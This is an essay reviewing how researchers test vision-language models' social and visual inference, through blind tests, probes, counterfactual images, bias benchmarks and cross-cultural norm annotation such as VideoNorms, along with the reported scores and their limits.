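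For the gift question, a warned model might consider why hosts generally put presents aside, while an unwarned model might report that the host smiled and put the box down carefully, then choose the polite explanation. A tester who relies on explicit guessing could therefore underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the clip.

Open-ended questions give models less to exploit. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 at least once but only four on every attempt. Most of its successes were luck, which a single attempt would not have revealed.

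#### Looking inside the model

A blind test can't directly show what a model does when it has the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour inside two open models as they answered medical and academic questions with the images. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model, when asked without the image, gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't tell. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations.

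The probes were trained on pairs of differently labelled rewordings of the same question about the same image, so that they couldn't simply rely on which topics tend to produce mirages. Probes that read the models' main internal pathway were right 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was less accurate on each set of questions. The models' internal state therefore seems to contain some information about whether an answer depends on the image, beyond what a reader could pick up from the wording.

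Another set of probes used the difference between a model's internal states with and without the image. Their accuracy was much higher, at 71–97%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on what the model writes without the image, and these probes had access to its internal state while it was writing that text.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on a set of radiology questions whose wording gave little help towards the right answer. This remains a hypothesis, which they did not test by altering the models' internal states. If they are right, rewriting a test's answer options would help with mirages that come from the text, but not with those in which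 the model internally represents something absent, such as a smiling host.

### Whether a high blind score is a fault

Good social knowledge should often produce the right answer without the clip, so a correct blind answer isn't necessarily a kind of cheating. In the earlier calculation, watching the clip didn't change the estimate of an observer who knew the local custom. But a blind test gives the same result for a model with that knowledge and for one that has learned to pick positive sentences.

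Removing the clip also can't show that a model ignored the clip when it was available. A model might infer from the question that the host is being polite, and also detect the careful way the host puts the box down. Either would be enough for the right answer, so the model would still answer correctly without the clip.

Knowledge about people can't identify the true statement about an unseen video every time, because some people in videos are upset and others aren't. The 100% score on Social-IQ must therefore come from a shortcut. The 63% on Social-IQ 2.0 is harder to interpret, because the repair that brought it close to chance removes the benefit of both knowledge and shortcuts. Once every option is true of some scene, knowing how people usually behave no longer helps a model choose between them without the video.

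Piercy and colleagues give a rough lower limit on how much shortcuts raise scores on their six benchmarks. A simple program that compares the text of the question and options, without any language model, scored about 5 points above chance on average. Gemini scored about 16 points above chance without the videos, so surface patterns in the text could account for about a third of its advantage. The rest might come from knowledge, subtler patterns in the wording, or test questions in Gemini's training data, but Piercy and colleagues do not commit to any of these explanations.

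One could also add social knowledge to a model and see whether its blind score rises. Guo and colleagues did this for a different purpose, first training T5-small on collections of everyday norms and moral judgements. Given only the question and options, the model's score rose from 62.4% to 72.9% on one version of the repaired Social-IQ, but changed by about two points or less on three others. Knowledge of norms can perhaps raise a blind score, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four versions showed a large gain and each result came from a single run.

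The two sources also overlap. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is about what created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". Without the image, GPT-6 Astra answered that it was a recent flash flood or mudflow, and invented uprooted trees as evidence. The answer draws on sound knowledge, since floods do leave mud and bring rescue workers, but it is also a shortcut because the question's wording mentions both.

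#### Giving people the same blind test

People have social knowledge but haven't trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset, so their blind scores make a useful comparison. In *Visual7W* (2015), groups of five online workers chose among four answers to questions about photographs that they couldn't see. Their majority answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for people who saw the photographs. On "why" questions, which are probably closest to social inference, the groups scored 43.9% without the photographs. A test about people's reasons will therefore probably have a blind score above chance, even if its wording is flawless.

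In *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), people answered questions about images in their own words without seeing the images, and got 7.86% right. A model trained on questions from the same dataset got 17.15% without the images, and the best model that saw the images got only 19.43%. People surely had more common sense than a neural network of 2016, so most of the first model's lead over them must have come from patterns in the dataset, such as which answers are common.

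That argument is weaker for today's models, which may have learned more about Chinese and Dutch etiquette than the average online worker has. Choosing participants by what they know would help. If people from Guangzhou did better than people from Rotterdam on a blind version of the gift question, the difference would point to knowledge, because any phrase in the options that gives away the answer should help both groups.

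No study appears to have asked people the questions from a recent social video benchmark without showing or describing the scene. *MMToM-QA* (2024) comes fairly close. Its 180 participants answered questions about household activities, some from text only, some from video only and some from both. But the text describes part of the scene, such as a cupcake inside a microwave, so even people without the video had some evidence. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 52 of 101 reports on visual question benchmarks have no human score of any kind. In their own experiments, people always saw the image, if only for 80 milliseconds.

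#### What happens if testers delete the questions

If nobody knows why a model can answer a question without the image, one option is to discard the question. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed 74–77% of the questions on three benchmarks.

Much of that is luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), or 49% with five options. The procedure would discard about half the questions in a sound test.

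Removing the questions a model can answer without the images also changes the mix of questions that remain. On the cleaned version of one microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, down from 61.5% and below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A likely reason is that the cleaning kept only questions on which the model's default answer was wrong. A social benchmark cleaned in this way would lose most of the scenes in which a host reacts to a gift as expected and keep those in which the host throws it in the bin, so a model could do well by always expecting people to be rude.

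## Experiments that set the visible evidence against expectation

If testers pair each expected scene with a matched surprising one, a model can't do well by always giving the expected answer or always giving the surprising one. Testers can then check whether its answers follow the scene or the expectation.

Suppose a tester films four versions of a scene in which a guest gives the host a book. Before the guest arrives, the host tells a friend either that they have wanted this book for years or that they can't stand it. When the host receives the book, they either smile or frown. The tester then asks the model whether the host is pleased.

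| | Host smiles | Host frowns |
|---|---|---|
| Host wanted the book | Face suggests pleased, situation suggests pleased | Face suggests displeased, situation suggests pleased |
| Host can't stand the book | Face suggests pleased, situation suggests displeased | Face suggests displeased, situation suggests displeased |

A model that relies only on the face and one that relies only on the situation give the same answers in the top-left and bottom-right cells. They give opposite answers in the other two cells, so those two show which source a model used. A blind test can't show this because it removes the face.

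Most models will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model answers "pleased" in 95% of runs with a smile and the wanted book, 60% with a frown and the wanted book, 70% with a smile and the unwanted book, and 10% with a frown and the unwanted book. Replacing the smile with a frown lowers the figure by 35 points when the book is wanted and 60 when it is unwanted, or 47.5 on average. Replacing the wanted book with the unwanted one lowers it by 25 points when the person smiles and 50 when they frown, or 37.5 on average. The face therefore has somewhat more influence than the situation, and its influence is greater when the book is unwanted.

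A test that sets a person's facial expression against their situation compares two kinds of perceptual evidence, and interpreting either one takes some background knowledge. For example, the viewer hears the host talk about the book, but can infer the host's feelings from this only by knowing that people usually enjoy getting what they want. A picture of a rabbit with four ears comes closer to setting evidence against knowledge, because nothing in the picture supports the answer "two".

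The right response also depends on what the tester changes. The model's answer should usually change if the host frowns instead of smiling, but it should stay the same if the tester changes only the host's skin colour. Any difference in the second case must come from the model's beliefs about groups of people.

### How people combine a face with a situation

The psychologists Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) proposed that people reason with a simple causal theory, in which events cause emotions and emotions cause expressions. Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, give the resulting formula, an application of Bayes' rule:

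P(e | s, f) ∝ P(e | s) × P(e | f) / P(e)

Here e is an emotion, s is the situation and f is the face. P(e | s) is how probable the emotion seems from the situation alone, P(e | f) is how probable it seems from the face alone, and P(e) is how common the emotion is in general. The first two terms each already reflect how common the emotion is, so the formula divides by P(e) to avoid counting it twice.

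For example, suppose hosts are pleased with a present 80% of the time. An observer who knows only that the host wanted the book puts the chance that the host is pleased at 90%, and one who sees only a faint frown puts it at 50%. For "pleased" the formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5625, and for "displeased" it gives 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.25. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives a probability of about 0.69 that the host is pleased. The 50% estimate from the face is evidence of displeasure because it is well below the usual 80%.

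Ong and colleagues tested the formula with a gambling game in which people knew how much a player had won and, in some experiments, saw a computer-drawn face. The formula closely matched people's judgements, but it assumes that the situation affects the face only through the emotion. That assumption is doubtful when someone receives a present. A host who hates the book may smile because the guest is watching, and an observer who applied the formula would give that smile too much weight.

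*Tracking the affective state of unseen persons* (Chen and Whitney, 2019) masked one character in silent videos and asked viewers to report from moment to moment how that character felt. The viewers' reports agreed with each other and largely matched those of people who could see the character, so the setting and the other people on screen were enough for a good guess. *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* (Ortega, Chen and Whitney, 2023) found that people with high scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits did worse on a similar task with 34 videos.

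Masking a character shows that context can be sufficient, but it doesn't measure how much people use context when they also see a face. Goel and colleagues studied this using 604 pairs of a written scenario and a photograph of an actor performing it. One group of about 840 people rated the scenarios for 13 emotions, a second group of similar size rated the faces, and a third rated the two together. They then checked which prediction best matched the third group's ratings.

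| Prediction from | Correlation with ratings of face and scenario together |
|---|---|
| Scenario alone | 0.865 |
| Ong and colleagues' formula | 0.840 |
| Face alone | 0.660 |

Adding the face to the prediction made it slightly worse. But for happiness and amusement, the formula did better than the scenario alone, and Goel and colleagues point out that people see happy faces more often than other expressions. In a nationally representative sample, the scenario alone gave the best prediction for 77% of participants, the formula for 20% and the face alone for 4%.

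These results don't show that people ignored the faces. The actors had posed for the same scenarios that the raters read, so face and scenario seldom disagreed, and a rater who used both would often give ratings close to those of a rater who used only the scenario. The written descriptions also included information that a viewer of the real scene would have to work out, such as that a woman is confronting a lover "who has rejected her". In moving scenes, the face and the context seem more evenly balanced. *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* cites earlier findings that they carry similar amounts of information about how someone feels.

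A two-by-two design would separate the sources better, but Goel and colleagues object that participants shown a frightened face with an infuriating situation may decide that one of the two must be a mistake and disregard it. The experiment would then exaggerate how often people choose between cues instead of combining them. Natural pairs avoid this problem but make the two influences harder to tell apart.

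### Models given faces and stories

In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) gave similar problems to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 567 people. In one story, Amy is applying to two colleges. Versions of the story differ in which one she wants to attend, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which one accepts her. Each question leaves out one element, such as her emotion or preference, which the model or person has to infer. Twenty stories produced 1,280 questions, half of which included a computer-generated face.

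The models did about as well as people at predicting the majority's answer. In one set of text-only stories, Claude chose the majority's emotion 62% of the time and individual participants did so 64% of the time. When the models also saw a face, they agreed with the majority on emotions 8.9 percentage points more often. But in one set of stories, Claude's agreement with people about what had happened to the character fell from 87% to 73% when the question included a face.

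Gandhi and colleagues chose each face to fit the emotion that psychological theory assigned to the story. Face and story were supposed to agree, so the study did not test conflict between them, and a model could have improved by using either more effectively. In one set of stories, however, the assigned emotion matched people's choices only 41% of the time, so some faces probably contradicted, by accident, what readers had concluded from the text. Analysing those items separately would come close to a test of conflict.

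Nobody appears to have published a full test of newer models that sets the face against the situation. The closest recent work sets one cue against another. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) sorts clips by whether the face reveals the emotion, the voice does, or the two agree. In one example, a man speaks calmly while his face shows sorrow, and the model Emotion-LLaMA follows the voice. For sound alone, *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) scores the speaker's words and tone on how pleasant, aroused and dominant they are, and estimates the mismatch between them. Three audio models made more errors when the mismatch was greater. The rise in errors doesn't show whether a model followed the words or the tone, and human listeners also struggle to tell whether the two conflict.

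### Four-eared rabbits and blue strawberries

Conflict tests on objects are more common and much more precise. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element in images of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then asked five leading models of the time neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers were the ones expected for the familiar version. Accuracy on animal legs was 2%.

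*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, with tighter controls. It used 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, mostly with small counts so that difficulty in counting would matter less. People were also tested on the same multiple-choice questions. A third test, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), covers a wider range of altered images, including clothing and medical images.

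| Test | Who answered | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
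| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The tests use different images, so the rise from 17% to about 50% doesn't measure progress. Within CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images but lower on altered ones than the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). A ranking based on ordinary images would not have shown this. The comparison with people slightly favours the people, because each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, while each model answered alone with its reasoning mode turned off. Turning that mode on for four models raised their accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average.

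The models' wrong answers are more informative than their scores. In CounterCount, 77% of the errors on altered images were exactly the usual number. A model that was just bad at counting would have spread its errors more widely. Models also gave the usual number much more often when a part was missing (64–67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22–36%). This matters for social cues that depend on something not having happened, such as an unopened present.

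The expectation seems to come from recognising the object. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed accuracy, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised it by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues found a larger effect from removing the backgrounds, which raised accuracy from 17% to 38%.

Colour gives almost the opposite result. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) recoloured objects to make pictures such as a blue strawberry, and asked three small open models two questions about each picture. "What color is this strawberry?" tests whether the model can report the visible colour, while "What color are most strawberries?" tests its general knowledge. The models answered the first correctly more than 80% of the time. On the second, LLaVA-Next scored 84% when the picture showed the usual colour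 but only 38% when the colour was altered, so what was visible often overrode what the model had learned about the object.

Models therefore don't consistently favour either knowledge or evidence. A likely reason for the difference is that colour covers the whole object, while counting legs requires finding each one, and a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without counting. With people, a model might similarly use a broad grin readily but miss a half-second glance at the door.

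Golovanevsky and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the models. When LLaVA-Next was asked about most strawberries but shown a blue one, "red" became more probable in the middle and later layers, but "blue" often overtook it in the last ones. To control which answer the model gave, they recorded its internal activations for both questions about the same picture, averaged the difference over many pictures, and added it to the activations while the model was answering. This switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual fact to what the picture showed. The picture and the question stayed the same, so the experiment changed only how the model weighed the picture against what it had already learned.

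*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same recoloured images but analyses only those for which a model gives the altered colour when asked about the picture and the usual colour when asked about the object in general. The model evidently has both pieces of information, so a wrong answer can't come from lacking one of them.

#### What carries over to people

These tests mostly concern objects, and a model should have weaker expectations about a host's feelings than about a rabbit's ears. Nearly every rabbit has two ears, but no single feeling is that common among people who receive a book. A clear cue should therefore overturn the expectation about the host more easily. But the cue is also harder to interpret, since a frown has more possible meanings than four visible ears.

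The results apply best to the first step of a social inference, describing what happened. A model that reports four legs on a five-legged puma could equally report a torn wrapper on an intact present. The counting tests provide much less evidence about norm errors, since counting legs requires no social expectation.

### Changing only the person

Some experiments keep the scene fixed and change who is in it. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used an image generator to make PAIRS, a set of 200 images. It shows 50 everyday scenes in four versions, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. The scenes are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a person in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and a person opening a window could be the owner or a burglar.

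An unbiased model can either respond that the picture doesn't settle the question, or rely on some other cue, such as an expensive suit, and give the same answer for all four people. The researchers scored each answer as 1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 for a refusal, then compared the groups' averages.

The four models tested were open models from 2023. All four chose the male-dominated occupation more often for men than for women, and they tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. On questions about wealth, education and other signs of status, three of the four favoured white people, and the difference was statistically significant for two. When the choice was between a criminal and an innocent explanation, the models treated Black and white people alike.

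Open-ended questions about the crime scenes gave less reassuring results. When asked to describe people or write stories about them, the models produced clearly biased text in three of the ten scenes. All four associated a Black man in an orange jumpsuit with crime or prison, but none made that association for the white woman in the same clothes. One model, mPLUG-Owl, also described guns that weren't there in images of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask. As in the puma example, this is a clear case of an expectation adding something to the description of a scene. A test that scored only the choice between two labels would have missed these biases.

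The design is limited because each crime comparison uses 60 answers per group from ten scenes, and because the image generator made small unintended changes to backgrounds and details. Fraser and Kiritchenko checked that these changes looked irrelevant to a human observer, but a model might still respond to them. The problem is greater with ordinary photographs, because pictures of men and women also tend to differ in the objects and places they show. Hirota (2025) argues in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* that such incidental features distort the measured bias.

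People can also disagree about whether a picture is ambiguous. Fraser and Kiritchenko ask whether the person in one aeroplane scene is a pilot or a flight attendant, and treat both as possible. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) reused the images, labelled the people in that scene pilots, and called the pictures very clear. If a model calls the women flight attendants, it has misread a cue under the 2025 label but filled a gap with a stereotype under the original design.

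### Adding the missing fact

*BBQ* (Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a text benchmark for social bias, separates those two cases by using two versions of each story, one that lacks the information needed to answer the question and one that includes it. In an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a 72-year-old and his grandson are at a concert hall, and the question is which of them has a hearing impairment. If the story includes no other details, the right answer is that there isn't enough information. If it adds that the grandfather took a seat at the back and the grandson asked for one at the front, the intended answer is the grandson.

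The ambiguous version tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when the story doesn't settle the answer, and the informative version tests whether it does so even when the story does. In the informative version, the evidence sometimes agrees with the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it, as in the two rows of the book example. In the original experiments, models were up to 3.4 points more accurate on average when the correct answer fitted the stereotype. But interpreting even an informative story takes some background knowledge. For example, the grandson might want a front seat because he can't see well, or because he loves the band.

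Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, turned 12,640 of BBQ's ambiguous cases into pictures. Each picture shows two people who differ in one respect, such as age or apparent wealth, and the researchers tried to match them otherwise on age, gender and race. The model has to choose the person on the left, the person on the right or "unknown", and "unknown" is always correct. All 23 open models chose it less often with pictures than with the original text, by 29 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell only from 95% to 85%, but InternVL3.5 38B fell from 91% to 38%. When models picked a person from the picture alone, they made the stereotypical choice 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

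To check that the models could see the difference between the two people, Rezaei and colleagues also asked questions such as "Which person looks wealthier?" Seven models answered 91–93% of these questions correctly. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision, answered 93% correctly but chose "unknown" for only 8% of the bias questions. Failure to see the difference therefore doesn't explain the result. The model identified the older person and then used age to answer a question that age doesn't settle.

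It is less certain that pictures themselves make models more biased, because the two versions also differ in other ways. The picture version drops the short story told in the text version, and its answer options give positions instead of naming the people. Putting back a neutral description of the scene recovered about 5 of the 29 points. BBQ's text has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned from it that "unknown" is often the right choice.

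Melange also leaves out the half of BBQ in which the context gives the answer. A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score, even if it would give the same answer about a man in scrubs whose badge reads "nurse". Adding such badges, some that fit the stereotype and some that don't, would show whether models can use a clear cue as well as answer "unknown" without one.

### Odd pictures, weak cues and human habits

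A model may fail on edited images because they can look strange and it has rarely processed anything similar. People scored 97.5% in CounterCount, which shows that the altered parts are visible to people but doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of a model's errors. The pattern of errors is better evidence, since strangeness alone wouldn't explain wrong answers that cluster on the usual number. Testers could also edit something irrelevant, such as the colour of the puma's collar, and check that the model can still count the legs. To test how models interpret people, testers can look for real scenes that defy expectation. Goel and colleagues cite research in which viewers couldn't tell from athletes' faces alone whether they had just won or lost, so unedited images of sport can provide such scenes.

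Following expectation can also be the sensible response to a weak cue. Suppose an observer thinks the odds against a rabbit having four ears are 10,000 to 1. A blurred photo that is 100 times as likely if the rabbit has four ears as if it has two still leaves the odds at 100 to 1 against. A sharp photo that is a million times as likely makes them 100 to 1 in favour. It is therefore reasonable for the observer to answer "two" to the first photo and "four" to the second.

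This defence doesn't fit the counting results. The altered parts were in plain view, and Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier that read the number of legs in the animal images from the models' visual components with 95% accuracy. The information had reached the model, even if the part that writes the answer couldn't easily use it. Alzahrani and colleagues also warned models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. That warning should make an unusual number of ears much less surprising, but average accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%.

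The defence is more plausible for PAIRS. Most nurses in the United States are women, and the prompt told models to choose one of two occupations, so a model that guessed from gender could be right more often than one that ignored it. But it would consistently misidentify female doctors and male nurses. Fraser and Kiritchenko's standard, that gender shouldn't affect the answer, is a judgement about fairness as well as accuracy. Melange let models answer "unknown" instead of forcing a choice, but many still guessed.

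People also rely on context. If most people judge a stranger's feelings mainly from the situation, a model that does the same is not making an unusual mistake. But when the question is about ears or legs, people go by what they see almost every time. They seem to adjust to how informative the visible evidence is, and a model's reliance on expectation is worrying mainly where the model doesn't make this adjustment.

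A tester could use Ong and colleagues' formula to measure that. They would collect a model's judgements from the face alone and from the situation alone, calculate what its judgement from both should be, and compare the result with its actual judgement. Varying the strength of the expression would show whether the model relies less on the situation as the face becomes clearer. Comparisons with the human figures would need some care, since Gandhi and colleagues' participants were all native English speakers, and people who grew up with other customs may expect different feelings from the same situation.

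## Similar scenes judged by people from different cultures

Suppose a researcher shows the gift clip to groups in Guangzhou and Rotterdam and asks everyone what the host did and whether it was polite. If both groups describe the same events but only the Rotterdam group calls the host impolite, the difference must come from their background knowledge.

Eye contact is a real cue, but people judge it by different customs. According to *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, most Western cultures treat a lack of eye contact in conversation as a hallmark of social dysfunction, while people in Japan consider eye contact less important and find a direct gaze unpleasant.

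### What has to stay the same

The argument works only if the groups agree about what happened, so researchers have to check that they do. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *'They Saw a Protest'*, showed people a video of a political demonstration. Viewers with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, even when they had the same belief about what the protest was for. If the researchers had asked only whether the protest was acceptable, they might have attributed the whole disagreement to values. However, "obstructed" and "threatened" are themselves interpretations, and the viewers might have agreed on a question that requires less inference, such as how far the protesters stood from the door.

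Both groups also need the same evidence. A Dutch viewer who speaks no Mandarin can't understand what the host says. Subtitles convey the words but not how formal they sound.

Viewers must also answer the same question. The Dutch word for "rude" may be harsher than the Chinese one, and a Dutch viewer who knows the Chinese custom could judge the host by either standard. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), which collected judgements of gestures from people in different regions, asked annotators whether a gesture could offend others, not whether it offended them personally. It also gave them a physical description and two pictures of each gesture, so they didn't have to work out what the gesture was.

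Survey researchers have tried to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale by asking everyone to rate the same anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person. This works only if everyone understands the vignette the same way. *Promises and pitfalls of anchoring vignettes* tested widely used health vignettes, including a set given to people in ten countries. It found that people from different countries and social groups often took the same text to describe different levels of health, so giving people identical material doesn't guarantee that they start from the same facts.

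Viewers from each culture should judge clips of people from both cultures. If Chinese viewers judge only Chinese clips and Dutch viewers only Dutch ones, a difference in their answers could come from the viewers or from the clips. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, participants in China and the Netherlands each watched 64 clips, half of Chinese people and half of Dutch people, and chose the emotion in each clip. Because they reported only the emotion, we can't tell from their answers whether viewers who disagreed had noticed the same cues.

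### American and Chinese television in VideoNorms

*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has separate fields for cues and norms, but each group of annotators judged only its own country's clips. The 15-second clips come from four American series (*Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory*, *The Office* and *Suits*) and four Chinese ones of similar genre and setting, such as the sitcom *iPartment* and the workplace drama *The Best Partner*.

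In a pilot, writing norms from scratch took annotators too long and left a lot of room for disagreement. Varimalla and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.0 Pro draft 511 entries for the American clips and 500 for the Chinese. Each entry gives the setting, the person concerned, the norm, a verdict on whether the person kept or broke it, and the verbal and nonverbal evidence. In one entry, a woman in an office greets a man with "Hey gorgeous". The norm is that Americans greet each other informally in casual settings, the verdict is that she kept it, and the nonverbal evidence is her friendly tone.

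Three American annotators then reviewed every entry for the American series, and three Chinese annotators reviewed every entry for the Chinese series. All six had lived in their own country all their lives and grew up speaking only its main language. They edited 18–26% of the fields for each American series and 42–53% for each Chinese one. Varimalla and colleagues conclude that fully automatic annotation is risky for cultures under-represented in training data. The table shows how often annotators changed some of the fields.

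| Field | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 5.0% | 56.8% |
| Norm | 17.0% | 57.9% |
| Verdict | 13.6% | 26.3% |
| Verbal evidence | 23.4% | 64.5% |
| Nonverbal evidence | 19.7% | 53.9% |

The Chinese annotators changed the description of the setting in more than half of the cases and the verdict in only about a quarter, so their edits don't seem to reflect only Gemini's mistakes about Chinese norms. The annotators may have found Gemini's Mandarin clumsy, or just been more thorough editors.

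All three annotators agreed on 54.0% of the American items but 14.2% of the Chinese ones. The editing also explains part of this gap, because annotators who all leave a draft unchanged agree automatically, while those who rewrite it rarely produce the same text. When annotators chose the same norm, they agreed about equally well in both countries on whether the character had followed it, with kappas of 0.59–0.76 for the American series and 0.59–0.73 for the Chinese series. The Chinese annotators mainly disagreed about which norm a scene illustrated.

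Varimalla and colleagues kept 273 American and 269 Chinese items for testing models. They included an item if all three annotators agreed. If the annotators split two to one, two more people voted, and the item needed four votes out of five. Only about 71 Chinese items were unanimous, so at least 198 of the 269, or 74%, must have started with a disagreement. The American annotators all agreed on about 276 items, enough to fill the American half without any disputed ones. The Chinese answer key may therefore be less certain, which would lower models' scores on the Chinese items even if they interpreted both sets of scenes equally well.

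### Whether models see Chinese scenes as well but judge them worse

Varimalla and colleagues tested seven fairly small open models. The models received 8 or 32 still frames from each clip, a machine-generated transcript and the norm, and judged whether the character kept or broke it. They mistook acceptable behaviour for a breach more often in the Chinese clips. When the character had kept the norm, the odds of a correct verdict were 57% higher for American clips. A model that judged 60% of these Chinese clips correctly, for example, would judge about 70% of the American ones correctly. There was no clear difference for actual breaches, but the Chinese half contains only about 46 of them.

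In a second task, the models also had to cite evidence, and GPT-5 scored it from 1 to 5 against the annotators' version. Scores up to 3 are meant to reflect whether the model noticed the cue, while 4 and 5 require it to interpret the cue in a culturally fitting way. In one clip, the annotators wrote that a woman showed sincerity by smiling and making eye contact with the people she was thanking. A model that mentioned a smile and a friendly conversation scored 3 because it identified the cue but not the sincerity. The scale doesn't completely separate noticing from interpreting, since an answer that misses the cue but whose reasoning is roughly right scores 2.

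The table shows the models' scores for their verdicts, their nonverbal evidence, and a third task, stating the norm themselves, which GPT-5 also scored from 1 to 5. The verdict scores are macro F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on kept and broken norms, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the American score, then the Chinese one.

| Model | Verdict | Nonverbal evidence | Stating the norm |
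|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 39.0 / 45.3 | 2.14 / 1.64 | 2.28 / 1.76 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.8 / 64.9 | 2.18 / 2.23 | 2.15 / 2.42 |
| InternVL3 | 57.7 / 37.5 | 2.41 / 2.63 | 2.32 / 2.76 |
| InternVL3.5 | 71.5 / 56.4 | 2.20 / 2.61 | 2.43 / 2.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 68.5 / 61.4 | 2.15 / 2.31 | 2.40 / 2.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.4 / 43.3 | 2.10 / 2.29 | 2.49 / 2.70 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 69.4 / 58.8 | 2.18 / 2.29 | 2.47 / 2.71 |

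Five of the seven models gave worse verdicts on the Chinese clips than on the American ones, but six cited nonverbal evidence that matched the annotators' at least as well as it did on the American clips. The models may see Chinese scenes about as well as American ones and judge them worse because they have less knowledge of Chinese norms, but these results don't establish that.

One problem with this conclusion is that the clips differ, so the Chinese cues may just have been easier to spot. Another is that GPT-5 scored the evidence only where the verdict was right. InternVL3 reached the right verdict on 148 of 259 American items but only 89 of 262 Chinese ones, and those 89 may be the scenes with the clearest cues. The same six models still scored higher for Chinese clips on the items that all seven got right, but those items are presumably the easiest.

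The automatic scoring adds some uncertainty. Experts checked 100 of GPT-5's scores for each country and disputed only five or six, so GPT-5 seems to have followed the scale. But it compared each answer with the annotators' notes, and a short, plain note is easier to match than a detailed one. The American and Chinese notes may differ in length and detail.

The verdict task also tests knowledge of norms less than it might seem to, because the prompt includes the norm, such as when Chinese hosts open gifts. When models had to produce the norm themselves, six of the seven did better on the Chinese clips, the opposite of what one would expect if they lacked Chinese social knowledge.

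Part of the gap in verdicts comes from the mix of items. Characters kept the norm in 64% of the American items and 83% of the Chinese ones, so random guessing would score about 49 on the American items and 44 on the Chinese ones. LLaVA-Next-Video scored 39.0 and 45.3, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering that the character had kept the norm.

The average nonverbal scores are all below 3, so models often failed to mention the cue that annotators relied on, whichever country the clip came from. Annotators sometimes cited tone of voice, which the models could not detect because they received no sound.

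### Removing the transcript or the pictures

Varimalla and colleagues also gave InternVL3.5 only the transcript or only the frames.

| Input | Verdict, American / Chinese | Nonverbal evidence, American / Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 / 42.5 | 1.79 / 1.17 |
| Video only | 55.6 / 61.5 | 2.23 / 2.46 |
| Both | 71.5 / 56.4 | 2.20 / 2.61 |

On the American clips, InternVL3.5 scored nearly as well with the transcript alone as with the transcript and frames together. On the Chinese clips, it scored lower with the transcript alone than it would have by always answering that the character had kept the norm, and it scored highest without the transcript. With only the frames, it scored higher on the Chinese clips than on the American ones. Much of its trouble with Chinese scenes therefore seems to come from the transcripts.

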